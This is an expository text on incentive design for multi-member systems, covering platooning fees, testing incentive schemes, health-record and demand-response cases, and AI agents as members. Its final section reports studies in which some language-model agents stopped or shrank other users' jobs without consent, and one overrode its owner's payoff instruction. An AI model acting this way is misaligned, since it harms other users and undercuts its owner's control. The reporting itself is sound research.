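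The comparison favours equal profit, but it doesn't consider whether groups would leave. Johansson and Mårtensson looked for Nash equilibria and didn't test whether several trucks could gain by changing their departure times together. The equal-profit rule also shares only the fuel saving, so a truck that waits bears the cost of waiting itself. A single owner of the trucks would take that cost into account.

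Vehicles can also take turns without payments or scores by changing places on the road. In *A Comparison of Mechanisms for Compensating Negative Impacts of System Integration*, Lesch, Krupitzer and colleagues tested methods for doing this, some borrowed from cycling teams, in 1,512 simulated runs. The methods mostly gave vehicles similar amounts of time in front.

The effect on other traffic depended on how the vehicles changed places. Traffic hardly slowed when the last vehicle overtook the platoon to become the leader, but a leader that moved into the overtaking lane and dropped back held up the cars behind it. With heavy traffic on two lanes and a platoon driving at 80 kilometres an hour, other drivers' trips took over 20 per cent longer than at their preferred speed, compared with 7 to 10 per cent when the platoon kept its order. The simulation ignored traffic law. It also didn't measure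 fuel, so it doesn't show how much of the saving the overtaking would use up.

### Paying for the service

A platooning service also has to cover its own costs. Bai, Johansson and colleagues, in *A Pricing Rule for Third-Party Platoon Coordination Service Provider*, let the provider keep a share α of each follower's saving P and divide the rest equally. In a platoon of n trucks, each truck receives

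(n − 1)(1 − α)P / n

If three trucks travel together with P = 20 euros and α = 1/4, they save 40 euros in total. The provider keeps 10 euros and each truck gets 10 euros.

In a simulation of 100 to 500 trucks on the Swedish road network, the total gain to trucks and provider was highest when the platooning service was free and fell steadily as the fee rose. An hour of following saved 57.5 kronor, while an hour of waiting cost 260. If two trucks split the saving and pay no fee, an hour of platooning is worth less than seven minutes of waiting to each. If the provider keeps half the saving, it is worth just over three minutes, so fewer trucks will wait for a partner. The provider's own profit rose with the fee at first, then fell. A provider without competitors would therefore choose a higher fee than is best for the trucks.

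Bai and colleagues also assume that the provider compensates any truck that waits in vain. This would make hauliers more willing to follow its advice, but the provider would bear the risk of its own bad predictions.

In *Business Models and Roles for Mediating Services in a Truck Platooning System-of-Systems*, Axelsson asks who should run the mediating service. If each haulier ran its own, trucks from different firms would have trouble finding one another. Road authorities would probably run a separate service in each country, but many long-distance trucks cross borders. An independent firm would have to invest without knowing whether enough trucks would join.

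Axelsson recommends that the truck makers jointly set up one worldwide service for matching and payments. There are fewer than ten major brands, and they have to agree on radio standards anyway. The makers would fit the equipment to every truck as standard and recover the cost through a fee for each kilometre in a platoon. Hauliers would pay only when they were saving fuel, and a leader could be paid instead of charged. Peloton had a similar model, which Lesch and colleagues describe: a truck in the fuel-saving position paid by the mile, and part of the fee went to the leader.

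Axelsson argues that an arrangement can work only if every party has a positive net present value, meaning its future income minus costs, with later years counting for less. The analysis has no figures to test this, and the truck makers would carry all the initial risk. A single platooning service would give each truck the widest choice of partners, but it would also have the pricing power that Bai and colleagues warn about. It would depend on the truck makers staying together, and Daimler has already dropped platooning.

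## Testing the scheme and correcting it in use

Like any incentive scheme, the truck makers' platooning service would rest on guesses about how its members would behave, such as how many hauliers would join, how long they would wait and what they would report. A coordinator can test such guesses cheaply in a computer model, then with people, then in a small trial. It also has to continue testing after launch, because members keep learning what the rules let them do.

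### A procedure for testing

Axelsson drew a seven-step procedure from the 2019 review of game theory in systems-of-systems. The table applies it to an invented case in which a grid operator wants factories to use less electricity on hot afternoons, when demand peaks.

| Step | What to settle | The factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem | The result wanted, how to measure it, and over what period | 100 megawatts less demand on the 20 hottest afternoons, for three summers |
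| 2. Players | Who decides, what they want, what they can do and what they know | Each factory knows its production plans; the operator sees only the meter |
| 3. Environment | Outside conditions that affect the payoffs | Weather, power prices, orders for the factories' goods |
| 4. Design options | The rules to compare, and what each costs | A flat fee or a price per megawatt; a day's notice or an hour's |
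| 5. Evaluation | How each option performs, usually in a simulation | Simulated summers under each rule |
| 6. Validation | Whether the result survives other assumptions, and real use | Hotter summers, greedier factories, then a pilot |
| 7. Reporting | Which assumptions and choices lie behind the result | A published model that the factories can criticise |

The period matters because a factory willing to shut a furnace for one afternoon may refuse to do it twenty times. The list of players can include outsiders, such as an attacker in a security problem. Here it might include consultants who advise factories on how to earn more from the scheme. The environment can also link players who never deal with each other, since one factory's demand raises the power price another pays.

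Axelsson expects the analyst to go back and forth between the model and the results. If all the simulated factories quit in the second summer, either the payment is too low or the model's estimate of their costs is wrong, and the operator has to find out which before changing the rule.

### What a simulation can show

Most systems-of-systems have too many members and options for anyone to solve the game analytically. The usual substitute is an agent-based simulation, in which a program represents each member and follows a decision rule. In Axelsson's platooning model, every truck reported its plans truthfully because it was programmed to. A simulation can test an incentive only if the programs can change their behaviour when another option would benefit them more.

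One way to do this is to hold all the other members to the scheme and let one member try every action in the model. Its temptation to deviate is

ε = best payoff it can find − payoff from doing what the scheme intends

Suppose a factory earns 300 by cutting its demand as asked, and the best alternative in the model earns 310. Then ε is 10, which makes the scheme look fairly safe. But ε would still be 10 in the simulation if the factory could earn 900 through a trick the modeller missed. A small ε shows only that none of the listed actions earns much more than complying. A large ε is good evidence of a flaw, provided the payoffs are roughly right. The operator should also simulate groups of factories deviating together, for the same reason that it checks the core.

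Results can depend heavily on details that nobody knows exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) demonstrates this with an example that can be adapted to factories. If one of ten factories joins whatever happens, the second joins once one other has joined, the third once two others have, and so on, all ten end up joining. If the second factory instead waits for two others, only the first ever joins, although the average number of others a factory waits for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An operator who simulates the scheme with one set of guesses could therefore be completely wrong about the outcome, which is why Axelsson treats varying the assumptions as the minimum form of validation.

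### What people and pilots add

Axelsson warns that game theory assumes rational decisions and that people often don't make them. In one set of tasks in Valencia-Romero and Grogan's experiment with paired designers, cooperation was the better choice whatever the partner did, but participants chose not to cooperate in 16 of 120 decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma tasks, they cooperated against their own interest in 54 of 120 decisions.

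Errors at that rate matter when a scheme needs every participant to respond. If each of ten factories independently fails to act in its own interest 13 per cent of the time, all ten act in their own interest on only 24 per cent of afternoons. A scheme that needs only eight of the ten would work on 86 per cent. Students playing for gift cards are only a rough guide to how factory managers will behave, so it would be better to test the simulated scheme on the actual managers and ask them to make as much money as they can, as they may find the trick worth 900.

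A pilot adds real stakes and real operating conditions. It needs a comparison, though. Suppose factories in a pilot cut their afternoon demand from 100 to 90 megawatts, while similar factories outside it went from 100 to 96 because the summer was cool. The estimated effect is then

(90 − 100) − (96 − 100) = −6

or 6 megawatts saved, and not 10. Few systems-of-systems have enough members to measure an effect like this precisely. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16s²/d² members, where s is the standard deviation between members and d is the effect to detect. If s is 10 megawatts and d is 5, that means 64 factories in each group. With a dozen factories, the operator could switch the payment on and off in alternate weeks, but then it has to check that they aren't just moving work from paid weeks into unpaid ones.

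Pilots tend to make a scheme look better than it is. The members who volunteer are often the keenest, and everyone knows that the result will decide whether funding continues. Members also have little reason to hire a consultant to find loopholes in a programme that may end within months.

### How much testing researchers have done

Axelsson's search in September 2018 found 99 papers, of which 31 applied game theory to systems-of-systems in enough depth to include in the review. The largest group, 12 studies, dealt with how members join and leave. Axelsson's slides on the review list 11 of these under formation and one under dissolution.

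Only nine of the 31 studies tried to find a Nash equilibrium. Four others mentioned the idea without using it, and 18 ignored it. Axelsson suggests that the games may be too complex for the analysis to be practical or even meaningful. That is a fair reason not to solve them exactly, but a study that looks for neither an equilibrium nor profitable deviations can show that cooperation would benefit the members without showing that they would cooperate. Only two studies used mechanism design. Most of the 31 named an application but used simplified cases, and their results had rarely come close to use in a working system.

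Later work has improved the analysis more than the testing. Valencia-Romero and Grogan extended their measures of fear and greed from two members to any number. For a given member, the method fixes the choices of some of the others, assumes the rest act together, and checks whether that member would gain by cooperating. With n members, there are 3ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ⁻¹ situations to check, or 5 for three members and 19,171 for ten.

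The method has been applied to a volunteer's dilemma, where one contribution is enough for everyone. For example, a group needs someone to host a shared server. A member gets 0 by hosting it, 1 if someone else does, and −2 if nobody does. With three members, three of the five situations are games of chicken, and two have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma because another member is already hosting. The prisoner's dilemma situations become more common as the group grows, so each member has more reason to leave the job to others. Removing some links between members can help, since a member with fewer neighbours has fewer people to rely on. This analysis is useful for finding weak points before building anything, but it doesn't test how real members behave.

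Boyd, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, in *Preliminary Evolutionary Network Model for Efficient Collaboration in Systems-of-Systems*, combined changing networks with evolutionary game theory, again in a simulation. Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Composition in Dynamic System of Systems*, reviewed 80 studies from 2019 to 2024 on connecting members while the whole is running. Simulation was also the most common form of evaluation there, and by their table only eight studies involved users, experts or other stakeholders. They worry that this favours solutions that do well in simulation but can't cope with real environments. Their review covers technical integration, so it doesn't directly update Axelsson's count, but nothing in it suggests that practical validation has caught up. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) still lists developing a general method of experimental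 testing among the field's problems.

Much of the best evidence therefore comes from schemes that governments and businesses launched without such tests, and then had to repair.

### Health records: paying for the wrong act

In 2009 the US Congress offered hospitals and doctors tens of billions of dollars to adopt electronic health records. One hope was that hospitals would share the records of patients who moved between them. To earn the money, a hospital had to install a certified system and meet requirements for using it.

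The payments increased hospitals' adoption of electronic health records. According to surveys by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the responsible federal agency, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic system rose from 9 per cent in 2008 to 84 per cent in 2015. Some of that rise would have happened without the payments. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that were eligible for the money with hospitals that were not. Among eligible hospitals, adoption grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 after they began. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between the two increases, about 8 points a year, is a reasonable estimate of the payments' effect.

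Hospitals were much slower to exchange records. In 2015 only 26 per cent could find, send and receive records electronically and merge them into their own systems. The requirements covered some exchange, but at one stage a hospital could meet them by sending electronic summaries for a little over 10 per cent of the patients it sent to other providers, and it could choose the easiest partners. There was little reward for sharing more than that, and there were reasons not to. A hospital that hands over its records makes it easier for patients to go to a competitor, and a software company can charge for connections that its customers can't get elsewhere.

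The gap between 84 and 26 per cent was the warning sign. A coordinator can see such a gap early if it measures both the joint result and whatever it pays for from the first day.

Congress turned to penalties in 2016, when it outlawed "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with access to or exchange of electronic health information. Software developers and exchange networks can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Doctors who break the law face lower Medicare pay and a public listing of their name and conduct (Reynolds, 2026, *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*). By 2023, 70 per cent of hospitals did all four kinds of exchange at least sometimes, though only 43 per cent did so routinely. These results can't be attributed to the law alone, because technology and public programmes changed over the same years.

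Complaints have been coming in faster. ASTP (2025), as ONC was then also known, had counted 1,336 possible claims of information blocking by the end of August 2025, or about 25 a month since the rules took effect in April 2021. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) put the total at 1,792 in the spring, and Reynolds reported 2,450 in October, which works out at about 65 a month over the winter and 100 a month since. But Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026) reported in July that blocking seemed to be getting less common among the organisations that pass records between providers, although some companies might still do it often.

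The two trends are compatible because they measure different things. Of the 1,792 claims, 1,096 came from patients and only 7 from exchange networks. So the count mostly reflects people trying to get their own records, and probably also publicity about the government's promise to enforce the law more actively. ONC stresses that a claim is an allegation, which may not have been investigated. An agency that judged its penalties by the number of complaints could easily overestimate or underestimate their effect.

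Pushing harder for exchange can also weaken scrutiny of requests, because a hospital that can be penalized for refusing has less reason to ask who is requesting the records and why. Headlines in Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* include a lawsuit by Epic, a large maker of record software, against a network over alleged misuse of medical records, and GuardDog Telehealth's admission of improper sharing. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reported that ONC had awarded a new contract to oversee the rules of the national exchange framework as the number of records passing through it grew rapidly.

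A better scheme would pay hospitals when records reach the clinicians who need them. The agency could sample patients who arrive at a new hospital, check whether the clinician had their earlier records in time, and reward both the sending and receiving hospitals if so. This would cost more than counting installed systems. Paying for each record sent would be cheaper, but it would give hospitals a reason to send thousands that nobody reads.

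### Electricity baselines: a falsified measure

Grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity when supplies are tight. The operator can't measure the reduction directly. It has to estimate how much the customer would otherwise have used, called the baseline, and usually does so from the customer's own recent consumption.

Two paper mills in Maine took advantage of this in a New England programme in 2007, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices US wholesale power markets. Each mill normally got much of its power from its own generator. During the days that set the baseline, the mills ran their generators less and bought more from the grid. They then returned to normal and were paid for the apparent reduction. The programme excluded from the baseline any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to reduce, so a mill that made an offer every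 day could keep its inflated baseline for months.

In 2013 one of them, Rumford Paper, agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return $2.8 million. FERC assessed a $5 million penalty against the other, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, and ordered it to return about $379,000. Lincoln contested this in court.

A hypothetical example shows why such a scheme is tempting. A mill needs 50 megawatts and normally generates 40 and buys 10. For eight hours a day over five days, it generates only 10 and buys 40. If bought power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than its own, this costs the mill an extra $24,000. When the mill goes back to buying 10, the operator counts a reduction of 30 megawatts. At $80 per megawatt-hour for eight hours a day, the mill earns $19,200 a day, so it is ahead after two days even though it has not cut its usual purchases.

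In general, let b be the number of days that set the baseline, c the extra cost of each unit bought on those days, p the payment per unit, and T the number of paid days before the baseline is renewed. Inflating the baseline pays when

pT > cb

Frequently renewing the baseline keeps T small. The operator can also choose the five baseline days afterward, at random from the last 30. The mill then has to buy extra power on all 30 days to get the full effect, and it needs eight paid days instead of two to profit. Neither fix is enough if T can reach 100.

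The operator can look for purchases that jump just before the baseline period, offers on every possible day, and payments for reductions that never show up in the region's total demand. A meter on the mill's generator would have exposed the trick at once. The most thorough fix is to drop the estimated baseline and have the mill buy a fixed quantity in advance, then let it sell back what it doesn't use. If the mill claims to need 40 megawatts, it has to pay for 40, so inflating the claim costs it money.

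Other schemes that pay for improvement, such as a payment for each routing entry withdrawn, share this weakness. The coordinator should ask how much a member would lose by making its performance look bad before improving it.

### Day-care fines: payment that displaces goodwill

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, while it changed little at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness stayed high.

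The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the teacher waiting, and that the fine turned this into a service they could buy. Suppose the embarrassment was worth 20 shekels to a parent and fell to 5 once there was a price. Being late now costs 15 in total, where it used to cost 20. A payment or penalty of size m improves behaviour only if

m > goodwill lost

so in this example a fine of 10 makes things worse and one of 30 would make them better.

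This study is small for one so influential in discussions of incentives. It covers ten centres in one city, and the fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered another explanation, which does not involve goodwill. Parents may have feared some unknown consequence, such as losing the place, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels. They would still know this after the fine was removed.

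Their other experiments that year suggest that the size of the payment matters. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, students collecting door to door for charity raised an average of 239 shekels without pay, 154 when promised 1 per cent of the takings, and 219 when promised 10 per cent. In other settings, payment often does not backfire. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed field evidence on 19 rewards for giving blood and found that 18 increased donations, even though this is a classic case where one might expect payment to backfire.

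Members of a system-of-systems are mostly organisations, which may not feel embarrassment as people do. The closest evidence comes from Norway, where patients who were ready to leave hospital often had no place in a municipal care home, and some hospitals could fine the municipality for the delay. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?*, found that patients stayed longer where fines were used, which they attributed to lost goodwill. However, places that used fines may have differed in other ways. In 2012 a national reform began charging every municipality about 4,000 kroner for each day of delay, and delays fell sharply. A high enough charge therefore seems to change a public body's behaviour, even if it reduces goodwill.

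Paying for a favour may weaken goodwill even when the members are organisations. A network engineer who tidies up routing entries as a favour to other operators may stop when the finance department starts treating the entries as a source of income. The risk seems greatest where the contribution depends on staff discretion and the payment is small. Warning signs include members quoting the tariff instead of apologising for a missed contribution, or dropping small unpaid extras. The coordinator can then raise the price until it covers the harm from a missed contribution, or pay only members' expenses and leave the favour itself unpaid. Goodwill may not return when the payment ends, so it is safer to try the payment on a few members first.

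### Changing the rules without losing trust

All these repairs change the terms after members have joined, and members know this can happen. Suppose a factory spends $50,000 on controls and earns $20,000 a year from the scheme, so it breaks even after two and a half years. Once it has bought the controls, it would stay in the scheme for much less, and the operator might cut the payment to $5,000 after the first year. Breaking even would then take seven years, and a factory that expects this won't buy the controls. So the operator should guarantee the original terms for at least three years to those who have already invested, and apply new terms to later investments.

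Members also need to know that good performance won't count against them. Suppose a factory earns $100 for each megawatt it cuts, at a cost of $40. If the operator responds by demanding half of every such megawatt free in all later years, the factory gains $60 now but loses $50 in each of those years. If the factory values each year's money at 0.8 times the previous year's, those losses are worth $200 today, more than the $60 gain, so it will hide how much it can cut. If the operator demands only a tenth, the losses are worth $40, and the factory will reveal its capacity. Economists call this incentive to hide capacity the ratchet effect, and it is one reason to fix the dates and formula for revisions before anyone joins.

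Closing a loophole should not have to wait three years. From the start, the rules can allow the operator to correct measurement errors at short notice, as long as it publishes the evidence and doesn't reclaim money from members who followed the rules as written. Deliberate falsification, as FERC alleged in Maine, should be dealt with through penalties.

Consulting members first can reveal problems that the coordinator hasn't seen. In December 2025, ONC proposed a large revision of its requirements for health record software. The final version, in October 2026, was much narrower (Landi 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It cut 14 criteria and revised seven but postponed the changes to the information-blocking rules (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software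 makers, welcomed the delay and said the agency had taken its objections seriously. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives 60 days' notice of most changes and starts some on 1 January 2027. The process was orderly, but it favours groups with an association to speak for them, and most complaints about information blocking come from individual patients.

It also helps to change one thing at a time and leave some members on the old terms for a while as a comparison. A new rule needs testing together with the existing ones. Another research problem listed in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* is to find the conditions under which rules that encourage honesty still do so when combined. Charges from outside the scheme can also interfere with it, as airport landing fees did with ADS-B.

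### Letting members leave

Yan and colleagues point out that members of an open system may withdraw if they don't expect the gains they hoped for. A coordinator can't prevent withdrawals, but it can make them less damaging.

A fair charge for leaving equals the harm to those who stay. Suppose it takes three months to replace a factory, and its absence costs the others $10,000 a month until then. The rule could require three months' notice, or $10,000 for each month short of that. A factory with an offer worth $12,000 a month more elsewhere will pay and leave at once, and no one is worse off. A factory whose offer is worth $8,000 a month more will serve out its notice. The charge should not apply if the coordinator has cut the payments or broken its own terms, because the member would be paying for the coordinator's decision.

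The agreement should also settle what happens to shared data and equipment when a member leaves, and which obligations continue afterward. A hospital that leaves an exchange network still has patients whose records other hospitals need. Members can agree on these points much more easily before anyone wants to leave, when none of them knows whether it will leave or stay.

When a member leaves, the coordinator should compare its reasons with the payoffs assumed in the second step of Axelsson's procedure. If a factory quits because each afternoon's shutdown spoiled a batch worth more than the payment, the model underestimated the factory's costs, and other factories with the same kind of furnace will probably leave too.

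## Designing incentives when the members are AI agents

Each factory in the grid operator's scheme for hot afternoons has to decide when to cut its demand. Its manager could leave this to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that reads messages, uses software tools and acts on its owner's behalf. The manager might tell the agent to earn what it can from the scheme without delaying any orders. The grid operator can't instruct the agent and can only set the terms for the factory.

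### Two links between the coordinator and the agent

For the factory to contribute, its owner must gain from the joint goal, and its agent must do what the owner wants. At the earlier payment of $100 and cost of $40 per megawatt, the owner gains $60 and wants to take part. But if the agent responds to only 70 per cent of the operator's requests, the owner gains an average of $42 per megawatt requested. Raising the payment to $120 gives the owner more reason to take part, but the agent still misses as many requests.

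The higher payment may still help indirectly, because it gives the owner more reason to buy a better agent or check on the current one. An agent that responded to 95 per cent of requests would earn the owner $15 more per request at the old payment and $20 more at the new one.

Before spending money, the coordinator should find out which link has failed. It can ask what the owner told the agent to do, then work out whether the factory would have contributed if the agent had followed those instructions. If so, the agent is at fault, and clearer messages may be enough. If not, the terms need to change. An agent can also err in the coordinator's favour by contributing when this costs the owner more than it earns. The scheme then appears to work until the owner checks the accounts and leaves.

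### What an offer of payment does to an agent

Offering an agent a payment is different from training it with a reward. In training, a developer scores the agent's attempts and adjusts its internal parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common and persists after the scoring stops. An offer to a finished agent is only text. It changes no parameters, and it affects behaviour only if the agent's training or its owner's instructions lead it to respond. A coordinator can make offers to any member's agent, but it can usually train only its own.

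Offering AI agents money seems to have little effect by itself. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving sudoku puzzles. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. However, the models couldn't spend the money, and some tasks left no room for improvement. For example, all the models added correctly without the promise.

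Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when winning would bring about an outcome they appear to prefer. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as different government policies, and their choices were consistent enough to predict further choices with 94 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised preferred the entry written for a favoured outcome in 51 per cent of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. Entries from models that were simply urged to do well won 77 per cent of comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful made the writing worse, so the models were not just ignoring the promises.

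Payoffs can have a strong effect when they are part of the agent's assigned goal. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an agent can do its own work and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost k to find a danger in its partner's case. Finding the danger makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share α of this. Helping therefore pays when

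α > 0.35 + k

GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when its share was 0.05 above this threshold and never when it was 0.05 below. Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 404 of 405 decisions just above the threshold and in none of 405 just below it.

Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 98 per cent of the decisions in which helping cost it more than it earned, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. A coordinator might welcome this, but an owner who had told the agent to maximise its own payoff would not. The coordinator could not rely on it either, because when Malenfant replaced the scripted partner with another agent that chose freely, Fable 5 helped in only 6 per cent of cases when helping cost 0.15.

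These results suggest paying the owner and encouraging the owner to state the payment in the agent's instructions. An instruction such as "Each megawatt we cut earns us $100 and costs us $40" gives the agent something to calculate with, whereas a promise to tip the agent probably doesn't.

Agents that pursue payoffs need the same arrangements as other self-interested members. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games where self-interest works against cooperation, and none cooperated when a game was played only once. Contracts and mediators helped most. Repeating the game helped much less when partners kept changing.

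In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Between real members, though, such a contract works only if the owners are bound to make the payments their agents agree to.

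### Separate agents for separate users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when several people's agents have to share a resource. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- In the software setting, four programmers want to merge corrections before a deadline but have only one or two test machines.
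- In the clinic, urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar. Each one displaces a routine patient, whom the agents then have to rebook.
- In the group-order setting, 4, 8 or 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request.

They compared a single agent serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The computing and software figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

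| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group-order setting, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents. In the computing setting, separate agents working without messages achieved only 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

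Free-riding doesn't explain these failures well. As the computing teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. An agent that does nothing presumably leaves its own user's jobs undone, so it isn't taking advantage of anyone. In the group orders, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but it reached that agent's working context in time in only 47 to 67 per cent.

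In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The group score therefore does not reflect the harm to independent owners, who might leave if other members' agents keep cancelling their jobs.

Different remedies worked in different settings. A lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the computing results at every team size, even when it could only give advice. In the clinic, instructions to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from relatives and finish the booking during the call raised Opus 5's result from 71 to 95 per cent. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that had failed. With Opus 5, 45 per cent of them succeeded when rerun unchanged, and 73 per cent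 succeeded when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

The single agent is a useful benchmark but often not a realistic option, because it sees every user's request and competing hauliers would be unlikely to share theirs. It also seems not to have had the extra clinic instructions, so we can't conclude from the team's 95 per cent that separate agents are better when both setups have good instructions. The researchers assigned values to the computing jobs but didn't show these values to the agents, which had to infer priorities from users' messages. Claude models judged whether agents had consent to interfere, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones.

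### Agents with the same goal

Teams of agents can do badly even when they all work for the same owner. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. The agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

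With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An owner therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent alone, or even by testing the team on another task.

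Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did notice. In a statistical analysis across models, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the recommender results less well.

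Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. Only the combination was reliable across models, but on the recommender it closed just part of the gap for Opus 4.6. The specification didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. All the models came from Anthropic, and one of them classified the agents' behaviour.

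These agents had no conflict of interest for a payment to correct. If all nine had shared a bonus, each could still have assumed that another was checking. The coordinator could pay one agent a bonus for checking, but it would first have to choose that agent, and the experiment suggests that this choice alone would bring much of the benefit. Of the five means of influence, the team needed an institution and better information.

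A safety lead could change independent members' systems only if their owners agreed. The example of the advisory lead in the computing setting suggests that a lead can be useful without the power to make changes, though that setting had no real owners to object to its advice.

Members that use the same model can also interfere with each other because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. The groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different random number than when all received the same one. A coordinator could likewise send each agent different advice about which service to use, whereas raising the payment for one service might make all nine switch to it.

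### Agents that learn what to pay one another

If nobody knows the right reward in advance, an agent might learn it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced an early method in which each agent learns a rule for rewarding others according to what they do. The agent estimates how a reward will change the others' learning, and how their new behaviour will affect its own results. Giving a reward also counts against the agent, so it has no reason to reward behaviour that doesn't benefit it. In the simplest version, the agent has a perfect model of how the others learn, which independent members would rarely provide.

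These rewards alter the agents during training. They can also stop working if the stakes change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for an older method that uses a fixed reward. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a reward of 1 is enough to sustain cooperation. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, the reward has to be 10, although the players face the same dilemma.

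Their own method, DRIVE, avoids the problem by using the difference between the agents' results, so it works at any scale. If both agents cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under DRIVE, the defector reports its 0, the other agent replies that it is 3 worse off, and the two swap results for training. The defector then learns from a score of −3, so defecting against a cooperator is worse than cooperating.

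In simulated games with up to 12 agents, DRIVE maintained cooperation under four patterns of changing payoffs, with brief dips under one of them. The 2020 method held up in one game and deteriorated in the others. But DRIVE isn't incentive compatible, because an agent can send a false difference and get an innocent agent penalised. Each owner would also have to build the exchange into its agent's training. DRIVE might suit manufacturers that agree on a common protocol before they train their products, but a coordinator can't impose it on agents already in use.

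A coordinator can learn which terms to offer without retraining any model. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model set income tax rates for 100 simulated workers, also played by a language model, and revised the rates based on how incomes and welfare responded. Welfare reached 62 per cent of the best level when the rates could be revised every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when they could be revised every 128 steps. Longer intervals brought no further gain.

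The runs with frequent revisions were also much shorter, but the planner made a similar number of revisions in both cases, about 39 and 47. The likely explanation is that the workers needed time to adjust before the planner could see the effects of its taxes. The simulation can't show how long real members would need.

### Markets among agents

Learning one set of terms for everybody may be impractical when many owners want different things. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets in which agents trade on their owners' behalf. If two people want the same holiday accommodation, for example, one person's agent could give way in return for credits and spend them later on something its owner cares about more.

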